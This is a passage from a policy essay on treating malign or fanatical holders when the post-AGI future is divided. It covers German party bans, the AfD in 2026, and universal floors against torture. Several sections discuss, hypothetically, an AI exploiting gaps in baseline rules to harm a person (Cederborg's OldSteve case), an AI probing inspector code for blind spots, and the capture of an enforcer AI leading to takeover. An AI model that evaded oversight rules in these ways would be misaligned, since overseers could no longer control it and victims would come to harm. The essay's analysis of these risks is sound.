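These arguments support different policies. Excluding a person means giving him nothing, while excluding a preference, as Harsanyi proposed, means that he keeps his share but his wish to hurt people carries no weight in joint decisions. Excluding preferences would help if an AI were combining everyone's wishes, because fanatics could not win concessions in a moral parliament by wanting something terrible. If the future were divided outright, each holder would act on his own wishes in his own territory, and the only way to exclude a preference would be to forbid him to act on it.

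Reducing a malign value system's share, instead of denying it one, is a compromise. At r = 20, cutting a malign share from 2 percent to 0.2 percent raises the value of the future from 0.58 to about 0.96. But a sadist who wants only one planet of victims could still have it with a thousandth of his original share, so the reduction does not help someone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering.

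It also matters whether the excluded party is a government or its people. Denying North Korea's rulers a share should not mean denying one to the 26 million people they rule, who are the regime's main victims. Dividing the future among individuals avoids this problem, but the regime has taught North Koreans since childhood to worship its leader, and some would presumably give him their shares.

### Reasons to count everyone

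In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what all of humanity would want on reflection. He included everyone because he did not want a few programmers to take over everyone else's destiny. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI, as they would have if they expected to be left out. A third reason was that moral views improve over time. If slave-owning societies had decided who was decent enough to shape the future, they would have preserved their own mistakes, and we have no guarantee that we would do better.

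Yudkowsky also expected reflection to remove much of the malice. When he later conceded that a malign minority could exploit the bargaining, he proposed changing its terms rather than excluding anyone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) discusses how to treat those with different values. One essay, *An even deeper atheism*, starts from the common fear that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless future. Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to other people, whose values also differ from one's own. Anyone who fully accepted this reasoning would have a reason to seize control from the rest of humanity.

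In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that decent people don't treat each other this way. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.) Decent people care somewhat about what others want, even when they find it pointless, and they respect boundaries around other people's bodies, property and freedom. These norms help people who disagree about what is valuable live together. Carlsmith doesn't think that having strange values automatically makes a being an enemy.

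Paperclips hurt nobody, though, while torture is an extreme violation of the victim's boundaries. So Carlsmith's argument is strong against excluding people whose aims are merely strange, but it doesn't support letting a torturer do as he likes. It does give some reason not to take everything from a would-be torturer if there is another way to stop him.

The most practical objection is that whoever has the power to exclude fanatics will use it against their opponents, because they have every reason to describe them as fanatics. *Prescribing Democracy?* (2015) compares party bans in Turkey, Spain and Germany. Turkey's constitutional court has closed about two dozen parties, many of them Kurdish or Islamist. In 1998 it banned the Welfare Party, which had led the government the year before. Some of the party's politicians regrouped under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and won the 2002 election.

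Even an honest judge would struggle to decide who counts as a fanatic, because fanaticism is a matter of degree. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people can have each of fanaticism's three defining traits to a different extent, and are most dangerous when they have all three strongly. The essay contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King, whose convictions were radical for his time but who rejected violence and stayed open to evidence. A test that measured only strength of conviction would wrongly class him as a fanatic.

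### Hiding one's values, or fighting

A rule that denies malign people a share gives them a reason to lie. Skilled manipulators are among those with the strongest reason, and they are the best at lying. The rule could also make honest people harder to help. A young man who half believes that heretics should burn might change his mind if he talked to someone, but he will keep quiet if admitting the thought could lose him a trillion star systems.

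People who expect to get nothing also have little to lose by fighting. Suppose again that malign holders have 2 percent and r is 20. Excluding all of them and giving their resources to good holders raises the value of the future from 0.58 to 1. Even if the attempt might start a war that destroyed everything, it would be worth making as long as the chance of war was below 42 percent. At r = 3 the future is worth 0.92 without exclusion, and the highest acceptable chance falls to 8 percent. A less destructive war would justify taking a higher chance. But the people who fight might include many who are not malign but expect the test to misjudge them. A reduced share gives all of them something to lose, so it should make war less likely than exclusion would.

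### How many innocent holders a test would exclude

Suppose 10,000 holders have equal shares of the future, and 200 of them (2 percent) are malign. A test catches 90 percent of the malign holders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It flags 180 malign holders and 490 innocent ones, or about 2.7 innocent for each malign. If the same test were applied to eight billion people, about 390 million innocent people would lose their share.

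The test flags so many innocent holders because they far outnumber malign ones. If only 0.2 percent of holders were malign, it would flag about 28 innocent holders for each malign one. At the original 2 percent, the ratio would rise to 4.9 innocent holders for each malign one if malign holders learned to fool the test and it caught only half of them.

| Rule | Malign holders excluded | Innocent holders excluded | Malign share afterwards | Value at r = 20 |
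|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.58 |
| Exclude anyone who fails one test | 180 | 490 | 0.21% | 0.95 |
| Exclude only those who fail two independent tests | 162 | about 25 | 0.39% | 0.92 |
| Give anyone who fails one test a tenth of a normal share | 0 | 0 | 0.40% | 0.92 |

Judged by total value, even the single test is a great success, although nearly three quarters of the people it excludes are innocent. The formula does not reflect this unfairness because it measures only the total good that holders achieve, not which of them get the chance. A second test removes most of the unfairness, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If two questionnaires both misclassified strict religious belief as cruelty, they would flag the same innocent people.

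Giving flagged holders a tenth of a normal share does almost as well as the second test. If everyone alive had started with an equal share, a tenth of one would still be more than almost anyone could use, whether the holder was a sadist or an innocent person flagged by mistake.

### Germany's militant democracy

Germany is a real example of how an institution has dealt with these problems. Its constitution targets parties that threaten democracy, not people who want others to suffer, but its courts also have to judge intentions from incomplete evidence.

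The term "militant democracy" comes from Karl Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). Loewenstein, a lawyer who had left Germany for the United States after the Nazis came to power, thought that fascists used democratic freedoms to destroy democracy, and that democracies should defend themselves by restricting those freedoms and banning parties. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* points out that he was responding to an emergency and did not work out a systematic moral justification. He used "authoritarian democracy" as a synonym for his methods. The jurist Hans Kelsen, whom the Nazis had also driven from his post, thought that a democracy must not interfere with political competition even to save itself.

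West Germany's 1949 constitution followed Loewenstein. It allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the federal government or one of the two houses of parliament can apply for a ban, so a party's accusers are nearly always its competitors. But judges decide, by a two-thirds majority, which partly addresses the fear that politicians will use bans to exclude their opponents.

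The Federal Constitutional Court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in October 1952, a year after it had won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony. In August 1956, after five years of proceedings, the court also banned the Communist Party, or KPD (Federal Constitutional Court, 1956). It ordered the party's liquidation and prohibited substitute organisations, and the party's representatives lost their seats. The communists had won only 2.2 percent in the previous federal election, but the court held that it could ban a party with no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

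The communist ban supports the worry about opponents. By the usual estimate, West German prosecutors investigated more than 100,000 suspected communists between 1951 and 1968, and courts convicted several thousand. Some of those convicted had already been prisoners of the Nazis. The constitution also lets the Constitutional Court strip an individual of basic rights for using them to fight democracy, which comes closer to excluding a person than a party ban does. The government has asked for this four times, and the court has never agreed.

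### What the court required in 2017

The National Democratic Party (NPD), another far-right party, survived two attempts to ban it. According to *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), the first failed on procedural grounds in 2003 because the party's leadership included intelligence service informants and nobody could be sure whose words the evidence contained. When the states tried again, they had to show that they had withdrawn all their informants from the leadership.

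The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) sets out the other requirements for banning a party. The party must aim to abolish or undermine a core principle such as human dignity, democracy or the rule of law. The court looks for this aim, whether declared or covert, in the party's programme, its publications and its leaders' statements. Ordinary members' conduct counts only if it reflects a basic tendency in the party. A resemblance to Nazism is evidence of unconstitutional aims but does not replace the other requirements. The party must also work systematically to put its aims into practice, and there must be "specific and weighty indications" that it could succeed, a requirement known as potentiality.

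The NPD met every requirement for a ban except the last, a chance of success. It worked systematically towards an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans. But it had fewer than 6,000 members, one seat in the European Parliament and none in any state parliament, so the judges unanimously refused to ban it. They dropped the 1956 rule that a party's chances don't matter. Rawls had proposed a similar test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that a society should restrict an intolerant sect only when it has good reason to think that free institutions are in danger.

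Potentiality makes sense as a test when the danger is that one party will take over the whole state. It would be a poor test for dividing the future, because a malign group with 1 percent of the territory could do great harm without any wider success. A more relevant part of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment says that a party can also meet the standard by creating an "atmosphere of fear" in a limited area, if this is likely to undermine free political participation there in the long term. The judges considered the village of Jamel in north-eastern Germany, where right-wing extremists dominate local life, but treated it as a special case. In a division of the future, the holder of every malign share would dominate everyone in it.

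The requirement of systematic action protects people who hold ugly opinions and do nothing about them, but a judge who waits for a holder to build torture chambers will be too late if nobody can take the territory back. In that case, the only useful evidence would be how people behaved before settlement, when most would-be torturers have little power to act on their wishes.

### Whether the sanctions worked

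The SRP never returned, but its voters were still there, and within three years a politician from another right-wing party, the German Party, was governing Lower Saxony. The NPD, founded in 1964, won seats in seven state parliaments by 1968. *Nachfolgeorganisationen von SRP und KPD nach den Verbotsurteilen des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2013), by the German parliament's research service, examines the front and successor organisations of both banned parties. A new communist party appeared in 1968, and the government tolerated it. Neither movement has come close to power in Germany, but a long economic boom and the unattractive example of communist East Germany may explain that better than the bans do.

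From 1972, West Germany kept people it considered radical, mostly on the left, out of public employment, and this may have backfired. *The Consequences of Punishing Political Ideologies in Democracies*, a preprint on this policy, argues that such measures can help new political challengers break through by giving them something to mobilise against.

After the court refused to ban the NPD in 2017, parliament amended the constitution to allow the milder penalty of excluding a party from state funding for six years, which requires no evidence that the party could succeed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) applied the rule for the first time, again unanimously. The party had changed its name, but the judges found that its aims were the same. It had 3,199 members at the end of 2020, and it had already lost its claim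 to regular funding by winning only 0.1 percent of the vote in the 2021 federal election. The ruling also ended tax advantages for the party's donors, but it added little to a decline that voters had already brought about.

### The AfD in late 2026

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) is a much harder case, because it has enough support to gain power. In September 2026 it won 43.8 percent of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt and fell three seats short of a majority, according to Stritzel's *Germany: AfD Seeks Power Through Backdoor Deal With CDU Defectors* (2026). The state parliament was due to vote on 8 December on whether to make the AfD's candidate state premier, and he was hoping for votes from conservative defectors.

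The dispute is therefore about the party's aims. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as confirmed right-wing extremist because, it said, the party disregards human dignity. The AfD sued, and in February 2026 a Cologne court largely granted its request for a temporary order against the classification. The main hearing is due to begin in March 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026) reports that state agencies classify the party's branches in five states as extremist. These classifications are not findings by the Constitutional Court, and nobody with the right to apply for a ban had done so by early December.

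Many lawyers think an application to ban the AfD would succeed. A group of experts who analysed the party's programmes, parliamentary motions and officials' statements rated its chances as good, according to a news agency report in Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026). In August more than a thousand jurists signed an open letter calling for ban proceedings, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026).

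Most of the opposition is political. Correctiv's running summary, *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, quotes conservative leaders who warn that a case could take years and fail, or make the party a martyr. In a May 2026 poll, 47 percent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one. Two prominent politicians have proposed a narrower case against the party's ethno-nationalist wing, focused on four eastern state branches. This would wrongly exclude fewer people, if the court could separate the wing from the party.

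The 2017 standard makes this difficulty worse. The court will not ban a party while it is small, and by the time the party is strong enough to ban, millions of voters may see a ban as an attempt to cheat them. Dividing the future would raise the same problem with a large malign group, but small groups would be easier to deal with because nobody would have to wait until they could win.

Officials have meanwhile prepared to limit what an AfD minister could do. Germany's state interior ministers used to decide unanimously, but now only 13 of the 16 need to agree, so one minister cannot block the rest. Parliament has also passed a bill that would let the intelligence services restrict cooperation with a state if there is factual evidence that cooperating would seriously harm overriding security interests. Saxony-Anhalt's voters would still have the government they chose, but it would have less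 power over the rest of Germany.

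## Proposals to give everyone a share but forbid some uses of it

Denying malign people a share means judging what they would do before they have done it, and any test will misjudge some of them. The alternative is to give everyone a share and forbid certain uses of it. A sadist could own a galaxy and fill it with palaces, but he could not torture anyone there. Such a rule is a universal floor, a minimum standard of treatment that applies in every share. Criminal law already works this way. A man who dreams of killing his wife can keep his house, but the law still forbids him to kill her there.

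Even an imperfect floor can make a large difference. Suppose it prevents a fraction f of the harm that malign holders would otherwise do, and that the resources they can no longer use for harm do no good either. The break-even share then rises from 1/(1 + r) to 1/(1 + (1 − f) × r).

| Harm prevented | Break-even share if r = 20 | If r = 100 | If r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
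| 50% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 83% | 50% | 9% |

A floor also weakens extortion. At r = 100, good holders facing a malign share of 1 percent would rather give up everything than see that share used for torture. If a floor prevents 90 percent of the harm, they would let the malign side have at most 11 percent in total to avoid the rest.

These figures are for the share of harm prevented, which may be much smaller than the share of torture sites that inspectors close, because the most efficient sites may be the best hidden. For someone who prioritizes preventing extreme suffering, the remaining 10 percent of the harm is still a catastrophe. If malign holders have 1 percent of the reachable universe, that 10 percent equals the suffering of 10^19 star systems full of victims.

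### Communities that people can leave

The simplest minimum protection is a right to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He proposed letting people start whatever communities they like and join any that will accept them. A community can ban private property or impose strict religious rules on its members. A central authority stops communities from attacking each other and protects everyone's right to leave.

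Nozick introduced the idea with a thought experiment in which you can create a world, and everyone in it, by imagining it. Every rational creature you imagine has the same power, so anyone you treat badly can imagine a better world and move there. Nozick called a world that its inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin". You could cheat by imagining companions whose greatest wish was to live under your rule, so Nozick ruled this out. Someone who designs digital minds could do the same, and a right to leave would not help minds that never want to leave.

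Real people also need to know that other places exist, and they need a way to get there and somebody to take them in. Nozick admitted that children were a difficult case. He thought somebody had to make sure they knew about the alternatives, but he did not work out how. A right to leave does not help animals, though Nozick argued elsewhere in the book that their suffering matters.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a good society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another and need not be liberal. Members must be free to leave, but the authorities should not force a community to treat its members better. In an earlier essay, he accepted that such communities might leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages, deny their members medical care and inflict cruel punishments.

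Kukathas tolerates this because he is more afraid of a central power that can correct every group. Such a power can persecute groups as well as reform them, and its mistakes affect everyone. Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, and many of the officials thought they were helping. But his argument is about groups whose cruelty is limited because they need their members and cannot create new ones at will.

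The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that the people who most need to leave a community are often the least able to. Girls in some traditional communities get little schooling and marry young, and leaving would mean losing everyone they know. In a future divided among value systems, the nearest other community might be light-years away.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed a way to protect children in a 2014 essay about an imaginary archipelago. A central government called UniGov lets each island run its own affairs, but it enforces strict laws on raising children and sends a representative to teach every child about the other islands and how to ask to leave. This would protect children much better than Kukathas's rule, provided that UniGov knows where they all are. Someone with a large computer could create a million childlike minds in an afternoon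 and delete them before a representative reached them.

The minds that do ask to leave would need computing power to run on. If neighbours had to provide it, a hostile holder could overwhelm them with refugees, and they would soon stop accepting any. One solution would be to require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough resources for it to live elsewhere.

### A separate utopia for each person

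In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, the blogger Roko (2024) adapts the archipelago to a world with superintelligent AI. Each person gets their own utopia, built by a personal AI called an Advocate that acts on what that person would want on reflection. People who want company can pool their resources. Baseline rules apply everywhere, such as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", and nobody may use a utopia as a weapon. Anyone who creates a mind needs its enthusiastic consent.

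Roko thinks separating people would remove most of the need for police. Most crimes happen between people who live near each other, and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta against a stranger on another continent. He also thinks people care much less about how the whole universe is arranged than about having a place to themselves (his example is a volcano lair).

This may well be true of ordinary criminals. But a sadist who can create his own victims doesn't need neighbours, so separation doesn't stop him and preventing the abuse depends entirely on the baseline rules.

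Thomas Cederborg, whose heretics thought experiment showed how a malign minority can bargain for more than its share, replied under Roko's post that the rules would fail even with perfect enforcement. He imagines a man called Bob who wishes nobody harm, but who wants his utopia to be built by an ethical AI and believes that an ethical AI has to punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's AI looks for a way to hurt Steve without breaking a rule.

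The AI creates OldSteve, the man Steve would have become in some particular circumstances. OldSteve believes that he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, although nobody is torturing him. Steve thinks of OldSteve as a version of himself and finds this horrific. The AI makes many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keeps them alive for a long time.

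Cederborg doesn't think forbidding this trick would help, because a clever AI would find others that no human could think of. He compares the problem to keeping an AI in a box. If it matters that an AI stays in the box, people should avoid building one that wants to get out, since they can only close the gaps they can find.

Roko answered that the AI inspectors checking for aggression need not be weaker than the Advocates. Cederborg replied that their strength makes no difference if the rules permit what Bob's AI did. That is true of inspectors who apply fixed rules literally. Inspectors as clever as Bob's AI could go by the purpose of the rules, as judges often do, and treat OldSteve as a victim of torture. But they would then be deciding what counts as cruelty in every utopia, which would give them much more power than enforcing fixed rules.

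### Vetoes, secrecy and consent

Roko also suggests giving a veto to anyone who objects to what happens in another utopia. A person could stop any computation by giving up as many resources as it uses, and both sets of resources would then be destroyed. This would work well against a torturer. If malign holders spend 1 percent of the universe on torture at a harm ratio of r = 100, the future is worth −0.01. If the others give up 1 percent to stop it, the future is worth 0.98, whatever the harm ratio. Malign holders could also extort much less. The others would let them have at most 2 percent in total, since a veto would leave the others with 98 percent.

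Cederborg pointed out that people could misuse the veto. Ten people who dislike nine others could each give up nine tenths of their share to destroy everything the nine have, and still live comfortably on the rest. A 55 percent majority could do the same to the other 45 percent. Together the two sides would lose 90 percent of all resources, but the majority might not miss what it gave up. Most people need only a small part of their share, which makes dividing up the future attractive but also makes the veto dangerous.

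Roko would ban threats, as most countries ban protection rackets, and he argued that a majority this hostile would have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg answered that such people need not threaten anyone, because they may just like the result. They might also not care enough to fight over the design beforehand, yet still destroy the minority once they could do so without giving up anything they valued. His cases require unusually spiteful groups, but if a rule lets any ten people destroy nine others, a few such groups would be enough to do great damage.

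Roko's other safeguard is a "cosmic block", which would let people hide their utopia from everyone else except for agreed tests, such as whether torture is happening there. Cederborg objected that OldSteve would not set off the test, so Steve would never hear of him and could not use the veto. Roko then proposed removing Steve from Bob's memory, so that Bob's AI would not know Steve existed. But this would also erase Bob's memory of every conversation he ever had about Steve, and a clever AI might still infer that Steve exists from his effects on other people. Roko conceded that the AI could also invent a similar person, "OldEve", and mistreat her instead.

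He finally turned to informed consent, perhaps backed up by tests of how much of a being's life is miserable. He admitted that this doesn't draw a clear line. Many people would want a utopia full of admirers, for instance, and the admirers might be better off elsewhere but still glad to exist. A ban on creating them would prevent lives that they would have enjoyed.

Such borderline cases matter less for the worst harms. A test that measured misery directly would catch OldSteve's case whatever he had consented to, and the authorities could set the limit high enough to leave the admirers alone. But nobody knows how to measure suffering in a digital mind, especially one built to hide it.

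### Ignoring hostile wishes

Cederborg would rather prevent AI systems from wanting to hurt anyone. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he proposes that an AI combining the wishes of many people should count a wish about a person, Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve approves of counting it. The AI would count a friend's wish for Steve to be happy, but not a fanatic's wish for Steve to burn, unless Steve agreed. The fanatics' delegates would then have no terrible outcome to vote for, and the heretics would have no reason to accept a lesser punishment.

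Cederborg wrote the rule for a single AI that acts for all humanity, but in the ELYSIUM discussion he applies the same principle to every powerful AI. Bob's AI would then have no motive to search for gaps. Cederborg says everyone can have this protection without contradiction, because it governs only which wishes an AI adopts and doesn't guarantee anyone a particular outcome. If everyone had a right to have all their wishes respected, those rights would conflict whenever two people wanted incompatible things. Cederborg regards the protection as necessary for a safe design but not sufficient.

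Roko objects that sharing influence over one AI's wishes would cause more conflict than giving people separate places. But the rule could also apply to AI systems that each serve one person in a separate place. Deciding what counts as concern is harder. An inquisitor who thinks pain will save Steve's soul would say he is acting for Steve's good. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would be enough, which is probably true for most cruelty. People who believe in punishment would complain that the rule ignores their wish to see murderers suffer, but it could still stop murderers, since potential victims' wishes about their own safety would count.

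The most serious gap is that the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI is combining. A sadist's wish for a planet of newly created victims concerns no one in that group, so the AI would count it. People who care about those victims could then face the same extortion as before. Extending the rule to every mind that anyone might create would rule out the sadist's planet, because such minds cannot approve of anything beforehand and so only kind wishes about them would count. But it might also rule out creating minds just because they are useful, and many holders would refuse to accept that restriction.

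ELYSIUM does better on this point, because its ban on torture covers minds created inside a utopia. Its consent rule is much less useful, since whoever designs a mind can also design it to consent. Animals cannot consent to being created, so the rule would forbid anyone to breed them if read strictly and leave them unprotected if read loosely.

Under both proposals, the beings at greatest risk don't exist yet when people settle the rules, so they depend on someone else to argue for them, as farm animals do now.

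### What a law would have to say

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes a universal ban on "deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering upon any sentient being", and suggests that this might be the most important provision in a founding constitution for whatever political order follows AGI. Without such a law, fanatics with broad sovereignty could do as they liked in their own territory, and they would still have a vote in joint decisions.

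Every qualification in the ban would permit some suffering. "Deliberately" would exempt an indifferent holder whose workers suffer because he never checked. "Involuntary" might exempt OldSteve, who consented, and "sentient" would let a holder who denies that software can feel anything say that the ban doesn't cover his victims. But without these words, far fewer holders would accept the law. People who care nothing for digital workers might sign a ban on sadism but refuse one that required them to redesign their workforce. For indifferent holders, paying for better treatment may be more realistic than prohibition.

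A narrow law that most holders of a share sign is better than a broad one that only kind people sign, because kind people wouldn't torture anyone even without a law. But holders have to sign before settlement, while the malign ones still have a reason to.

### The danger of the enforcer

Somebody has to enforce the floor against a holder who ignores it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the first project to build superintelligence might be able to quickly build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, stop others from developing superintelligence and keep them out of space. The essay calls this speculative. An enforcer that could stop any holder anywhere would need many of these powers, so anyone who captured it could become a singleton.

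The risk of capture limits how much a floor is worth. Suppose malign holders have 2 percent of the future and r is 20. The future is worth 0.58 without a floor and 0.94 with one that prevents 90 percent of the harm. If a malign person captures the enforcer and takes over everything, the future is worth −20, so the enforcer is worth creating only if the chance of this is below about 1.7 percent. With a malign share of 1 percent and r at 100, the limit is about 0.9 percent. For high values of r, the limit is roughly the malign share multiplied by the fraction of the harm that the enforcer would prevent, so if malign holders are rare, the enforcer has to be very hard to capture.

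### A short list and a high threshold

One way to reduce this danger is to limit the enforcer to preventing a short list of harms, such as torture and attacks on other holders. It would then have no reason to inspect schools, churches or elections, and people would notice if it started to. But a narrow mandate can expand in practice, as NATO's did in Libya when a mission to protect civilians helped to overthrow the government.

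The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture already monitors a very short list of forbidden acts. It can visit any place where a member state holds prisoners. It reports to the government in confidence, but if the government refuses to cooperate, the committee can issue a public statement by a two-thirds vote, as it has done with Turkey and Russia. It cannot free prisoners, which is presumably why so many governments let it in. In 2025 Russia passed a law to leave the underlying convention.

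A supermajority could decide when to use force. Russia and China together vetoed UN Security Council drafts on Syria in 2014 and on North Korea in 2022 that 13 of the 15 members supported. Both drafts would have passed under a three-quarters rule with no veto. The 1979 draft calling on foreign troops to leave Cambodia, where Vietnam's army had just driven out the Khmer Rouge, would have passed too. So a supermajority rule stops one or two allies from protecting a torturer, but most states can still agree on the wrong thing. If more than a quarter of holders don't care about digital minds, they could also block any rescue of those minds.

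How well a ban on some uses works depends partly on what happens when the shareholders can't agree on enforcing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded one, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or embarrassment. A body enforcing the ban could let inspections go ahead unless a supermajority objects, but require a supermajority to authorize force.

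The same kind of rule could keep the strongest power from controlling the enforcer. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed in 2025 that Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, could be a model for governing AGI. The United States held about 61 percent of the votes at first, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so it could block them but not make them alone.

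### Inspectors that keep secrets

Holders may refuse inspection because they fear spying, and a torturer can claim the same fear to avoid being caught. An AI inspector could examine everything in a share and report only whether it found a violation. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a simpler version for nuclear weapons. Their devices would measure a warhead's radiation and show a green or red light, without revealing its design. No arms treaty has used them.

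Forethought's nightwatchman essay proposes sending AI monitors with every space probe, so they would already be there when a violation happened. These monitors could be limited to reporting, which would make them less dangerous if someone took control of them, since the worst they could do is lie or leak information. But a distant monitor's reports would arrive far too late, so it would need the power to act on the spot. Everyone with a share would then have to accept an armed AI that someone else had helped to design.

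Everyone would also want to examine an inspector's code for hidden loyalties before accepting it. A malign holder's AI could study the same code and look for kinds of minds whose suffering the inspector would not report. Cederborg's objection therefore applies here too. The best answer may be to let inspectors learn and change, but that would make it harder for anyone to be sure what they will do.

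### Control of computing power

Digital victims need hardware to run on, so whoever controls the hardware could enforce a minimum standard of treatment without military force. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compares advanced chips with uranium. Controls on uranium since the 1940s have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine states now have, and chips may be the ingredient of AI that is easiest to monitor. The paper discusses measures such as export controls, action against smuggling, and chips that can verify their own location.

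Export controls deny chips to whole countries, regardless of how those countries would use them. A guaranteed minimum share for everyone would need conditions on use instead. In 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security suggested chips that run at full power only while an authority keeps renewing their licence. The authority could renew the licence of every holder who passed inspection and refuse it to a torturer.

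This might work while a handful of companies make all the advanced chips, but a holder with its own star system and capable AI could make chips for itself. The authority that renews licences could also switch off its political opponents' chips, so it would need the same safeguards as any other enforcer.

### Preparing before the division

Several recent proposals would reduce the risk that one person seizes the enforcer, or takes everything and leaves the enforcer with no purpose. *How to make the future better* recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company or commander controls all of it, and restricting the use of AI to help with coups. It also recommends export controls to slow autocracies down, along with credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

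These measures would come early, while governments can still pass laws that powerful people have to obey. They are mostly meant to prevent a dictatorship on Earth, and would do little about a malign holder who gets a share by agreement. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* comes closer to addressing that problem, because its priorities also include the governance of deep space and a system of rights for AI. If digital minds had legal rights before the division, their protection would not have to wait for enough holders to add it to the agreement. A holder could still illegally torture digital minds in a distant galaxy, but he would have accepted his share knowing that they had rights.
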